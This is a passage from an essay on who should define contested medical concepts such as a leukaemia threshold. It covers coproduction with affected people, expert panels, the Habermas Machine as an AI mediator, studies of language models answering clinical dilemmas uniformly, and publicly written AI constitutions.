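Her proposal explains part of what went wrong when psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, since they gave gay people no part in the decision. But openness alone might not have corrected the error, because a panel that faithfully represented American opinion in 1960 would probably have kept the diagnosis. Social objectivity gives a better result if it requires the panel to answer good criticisms, however few people make them, but somebody then has to judge which criticisms are good.

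A language model could help such a panel by generating objections that none of its members would think of. It could even write a definition that met every recorded objection. But if the model also had the final say on whether the definition met them, the people who objected would have no one to persuade.

### Defining a concept with the people it affects

*Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) describes three ways for researchers to handle a thick concept. They can remove the evaluation and treat the word as a technical term. They can make the value judgement themselves and defend it, as some psychologists do when they argue that a good society is one that makes its citizens happy. Or they can settle the judgement through a legitimate political process that includes the people whose lives the research may change.

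Alexandrova and Fabian prefer to settle the meaning of contested concepts through the political process when research is close to policy. Treating "need" as a technical term for expected cost, for example, would let a manufacturer avoid responsibility for what hospitals did with the score. Researchers who rely on their own values risk coercing people who do not share them. Some British economists identified mental illness as the strongest determinant of life satisfaction and recommended a form of talking therapy as the most cost-effective policy. If officials made that therapy a condition of unemployment benefit, a claimant could lose money for rejecting the economists' idea of a good life. Alexandrova and Fabian allow researchers more freedom when a study is highly theoretical or when its result holds under any reasonable definition.

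Their own method is coproduction, in which researchers share power over a definition with the people it affects and the staff who will use it. They divide the work into defining what the concept covers, choosing a scale, and writing procedures for applying it. For the leukaemia threshold, people like Peter Allen would know most about how the label affects a person's life. Haematologists would know most about measuring B cells, and laboratory staff and family doctors would know most about what happens when an unexpected result arrives. Each group could comment on every part of the work.

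Alexandrova and Fabian worked with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that wanted to know whether its clients were "thriving". First, 1,550 clients answered a survey. A working group of clients, charity staff and academics then conducted 23 interviews, in which members of each group interviewed members of the others. The academics sorted the answers into themes, which the whole group debated and revised. Another twelve people who had experienced financial hardship checked the result before it went back to the charity's clients in a second survey. The project paid the clients who took part and planned to credit them as co-authors.

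The group agreed on an account of thriving but had not produced a fully validated scale by the time of the paper. The charity had already found existing measures unsuitable. Some questionnaires were too long for someone desperate for money, and general questions about well-being barely registered the effects of the charity's help. A researcher who never hands out the forms could easily miss these faults.

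The project shows that coproduction is possible in a favourable setting. Turn2us had long experience of such work, and the participants broadly shared its aims. A group defining leukaemia would include insurers with money at stake. It would also have to speak for people with 8 billion B cells who do not know that the definition affects them because they have never had a blood test.

Alexandrova and Fabian concede that their method may not suit national statistics and may produce technically weaker measures. They also concede that it can become a box-ticking exercise and that special interests can use it for public relations. But they point out that the present system has drawbacks too. Patients may say an ability is crucial to their quality of life, and statisticians may then delete the question about it because the answers lack the right statistical properties.

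### Experts, delay and urgent definitions

One reply to the democratic argument is that experts already make these decisions for the public. Expert panels set the thresholds for high blood pressure and osteoporosis without a public vote. If the argument rules out an AI system, it seems to rule out those panels too.

A defender of the argument can accept that many panels have conflicts of interest and that, as Estlund objects, expertise alone does not give anyone the right to rule. But panel members publish under their own names, other doctors dispute their conclusions, and public bodies can refuse to adopt them. An AI system whose proposals went through the same process would be about as democratic as a panel. The argument is therefore a reason to make both more open to challenge, and it is strongest against a definition of health that is adopted without this process because it came with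 the software.

Public deliberation is also slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans et al., 2026) describes how Americans changed the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Critics feared the old rules were unfair to the elderly and to some demographic groups. Everyone affected could contribute to a series of public consultations, which led to a formula that weighs ten factors. Doctors and patient groups praised the formula, but the process took 20 years, too long for many people who were on the waiting list when it began.

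Tessler and colleagues note that groups with more time, better coordination or more knowledge of the process can dominate a consultation. For example, a retired executive with slightly raised blood pressure can attend six evening meetings more easily than a cleaner with two jobs and severe asthma, so a definition of health that came out of those meetings might suit the executive better. Paying participants, as the Turn2us project did, reduces this problem but makes deliberation more expensive.

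In an outbreak of a new infection, hospitals need to know within days who counts as a case so they can decide whom to isolate. That urgency justifies adopting a definition before the public has deliberated, but only a temporary one. A health department could adopt an AI model's proposal immediately and have it expire after three months unless a body that had heard from patients renewed it. Few disputed definitions are this urgent. Doctors have argued for decades about where high blood pressure and osteoporosis begin, so there was time to ask the people affected.

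### One answer where doctors disagree

An AI system could also make an unsettled question look settled. Chandak and colleagues tested this with ValuePrism, their set of 50 clinical dilemmas. About half of the dilemmas had clearly divided the study's 25 doctors. The researchers gave each of twelve models every dilemma ten times and measured how much the answers varied.

The measure of disagreement was entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), where p is the share of answers favouring one of two options. It is 0 when all ten answers are identical, about 0.47 when nine of ten agree, and 1 when they split evenly. Across the dilemmas, eleven of the twelve models had a median entropy of 0, while the doctors' median was 0.855, equivalent to a vote of 18 to 7.

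Those two figures are not directly comparable, because each doctor answered only once. A fairer test compares them dilemma by dilemma, and the models' answers were no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided the doctors. The correlation between a model's inconsistency and the doctors' disagreement averaged −0.005 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 in individual models. A user therefore cannot tell from the consistency of a model's answers whether doctors agree.

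The instruction to choose an option does not explain this steadiness. When Chandak and colleagues removed that instruction, about 99% of responses still recommended an option. The models' answers also depended on the content of the cases, since reversing the ethically important details of a case changed 23% of choices, far more than rewording did.

The models' explanations showed more of the disagreement than their recommendations did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the explanations averaged 0.86 for mentioning the values that favoured each side. Someone who read a whole answer would usually learn there was a case for the other option. Software that recorded only the recommendation would lose that information.

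Most of the models' priorities fell within the range found among the doctors, so the greater danger is that a model repeats one ordinary doctor's values everywhere, not that its values are strange. Suppose 1,000 patients face a dilemma that splits doctors 18 to 7. About 280 would hear the minority recommendation if each saw a different doctor, but none would if they all consulted one model that always gave the majority recommendation. A model's values could also affect health spending. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which doctors' beliefs about appropriate treatment predicted regional differences in spending better than patients' preferences did.

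A threshold has to be uniform, but even then a hospital could adopt a popular model's answer as a rule and never discover that its own doctors would have disagreed with one another. The study cannot show how often this would happen. Its doctors were volunteers, mostly from American academic medical centres, and its cases concerned the care of individual patients and were designed to leave no obvious third option.

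### AI as a mediator

AI might also make public deliberation faster and fairer. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system called the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. The system works in five steps:

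1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the program combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes.
4. The people rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
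5. The system revises the statement, and the people vote again.

Combining rankings tends to favour compromises. Suppose five people rank three drafts about leukaemia. Draft A keeps the threshold at 5 billion cells. Draft B raises it to 10 billion but requires a warning letter to anyone above 5 billion. Draft C raises it to 10 billion without requiring a letter. Two people prefer A, then B, then C. Two prefer C, then B, then A. The last prefers B, then A, then C. B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so it wins although only one person ranked it first.

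The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In 75 groups of six, the researchers picked one member at random to act as mediator. They trained the mediators and offered them a bonus for writing statements the others liked. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, at about 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

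Between 64% and 68% of participants preferred the statements revised in response to criticism to the first versions. In another experiment, people ranked these revisions above versions that ignored the criticisms. Group members' views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the population produced similar results.

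The system beat briefly trained amateurs by 56% to 44%, but that does not show it would beat a professional mediator. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no more likely to be fair summaries or to include the minority's view. The system did, however, give minority opinions roughly proportionate weight at first, and more than that after the criticisms. It did not check facts, so a group that was wrong about how leukaemia progresses could have agreed on a statement that repeated the mistake.

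Critics have since questioned the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two objections. Volpe argues that Habermas never made consensus the purpose of deliberation. Palomo Hernández argues that the system's training data, target and voting rule each build in some view of what deliberation is for. Mouffe's theory suggests a further objection, that a statement everyone can sign may leave out what they disagree about. In the leukaemia example, draft B would win even though no one had settled how much distress an early warning is worth.

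The participants also never spoke to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic life. People may be more honest in private mediation because nobody else is watching. But a haematologist who only reads a summary of Peter Allen's views may be less moved than one who has to answer him.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An assembly that used AI to facilitate a discussion of AI's role in medicine could therefore lose many of the people most likely to object.

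Tessler and colleagues (2026) consider how to include far more people. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone, and participants could inspect the statements at every stage. Nobody has shown that this works, and the researchers warn that large groups might get bland statements, or ones that include opinions nobody expressed.

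Seating would also affect the result. If 100 of the residents had lost their insurance after a diagnosis and sat one to a table, their concern might get half a sentence in each table's statement and be dropped at the next stage. If they sat together, ten tables would put insurance first. The system's predicted rankings could also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, so their views would count for less. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

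The cleaner with two jobs would still be short of time even if the AI mediator were perfect. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediators make it faster to combine opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper explores AI representatives that would deliberate on people's behalf. The cleaner's representative would have to predict how she would respond to arguments she had never heard. This is hard because discussion can change people's minds, as it did in the interviews about kidney allocation.

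### Constitutions written by the public

Citizens could write the principles that every model has to follow, instead of helping to define one disease. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in governing generative AI. Moats and Ganguly reviewed the results in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (2025) and found that the teams shared several assumptions they seldom stated. Moats and Ganguly encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. A company that pays for a consultation can also decide what the public is asked and whether to act on the answers.

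Abiri would take that choice away from companies. Citizens would draft a constitution through public hearings, assemblies and online consultations. The law would require developers, or give them strong incentives, to use it in training every frontier model that operates in the country, whether a private company's or the government's. He presents this as a thought experiment that assumes training a model on written principles works as developers say it does.

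Abiri argues that a company's list of principles has no community behind it. A public constitution would have one, but neither would do much to explain how a model had treated a particular patient.

Such a constitution could require anyone who defines a disease to consider how the label affects people, and could give patients a right to challenge the definition. It could hardly specify a figure like 10 billion cells per litre. Somebody has to turn "avoid needless harm" into a number, and most of the disagreement is over that step. The model would choose the number unless a panel or one of Abiri's courts did.

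Requiring every model to follow the same constitution could also make the models more alike. Chandak and colleagues found that today's models differ considerably in their priorities, so a patient who distrusts one can at least consult another. A constitution could protect some of this variety by requiring models to explain the main rival views of a disputed condition, which would fit Mouffe's position better than a single approved answer.

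### Drafting, summarising and deciding

A committee can use an AI model's draft definition of health without giving the model any authority, just as a parliament can pass a bill that a clerk wrote. The draft binds nobody until the committee decides to adopt it, and that decision changes what a patient can claim and what a laboratory must print.

A summary of a debate binds nobody, but it can misreport what people said. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, points out that researchers know much more about how to assess a translation than a synthesis of a political debate. He describes many current tools as an "engineers' democracy" that offers improved surveys instead of deliberation.

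A drafter or summariser can have more influence than its formal authority suggests. If a system writes thirty drafts and shows a panel four, it has ruled out most of the options before the panel meets. If 40,000 people comment on a proposed definition and the panel reads only a two-page summary, an objection left out of the summary will have no effect, however good it is. The Habermas Machine used predicted votes to choose among its drafts, but real people voted afterwards. If an organiser had trusted the predictions enough to skip that vote, the same software would have made the decision.

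Panel members can limit this influence by putting their own drafts on the ballot beside the system's. Contributors can also check how a summary used their comments, and the panel can read a random sample of the originals. Neither check would help a man with 8 billion cells per litre once a threshold of 5 billion was in force, and he would need to find someone with the power to change the threshold.
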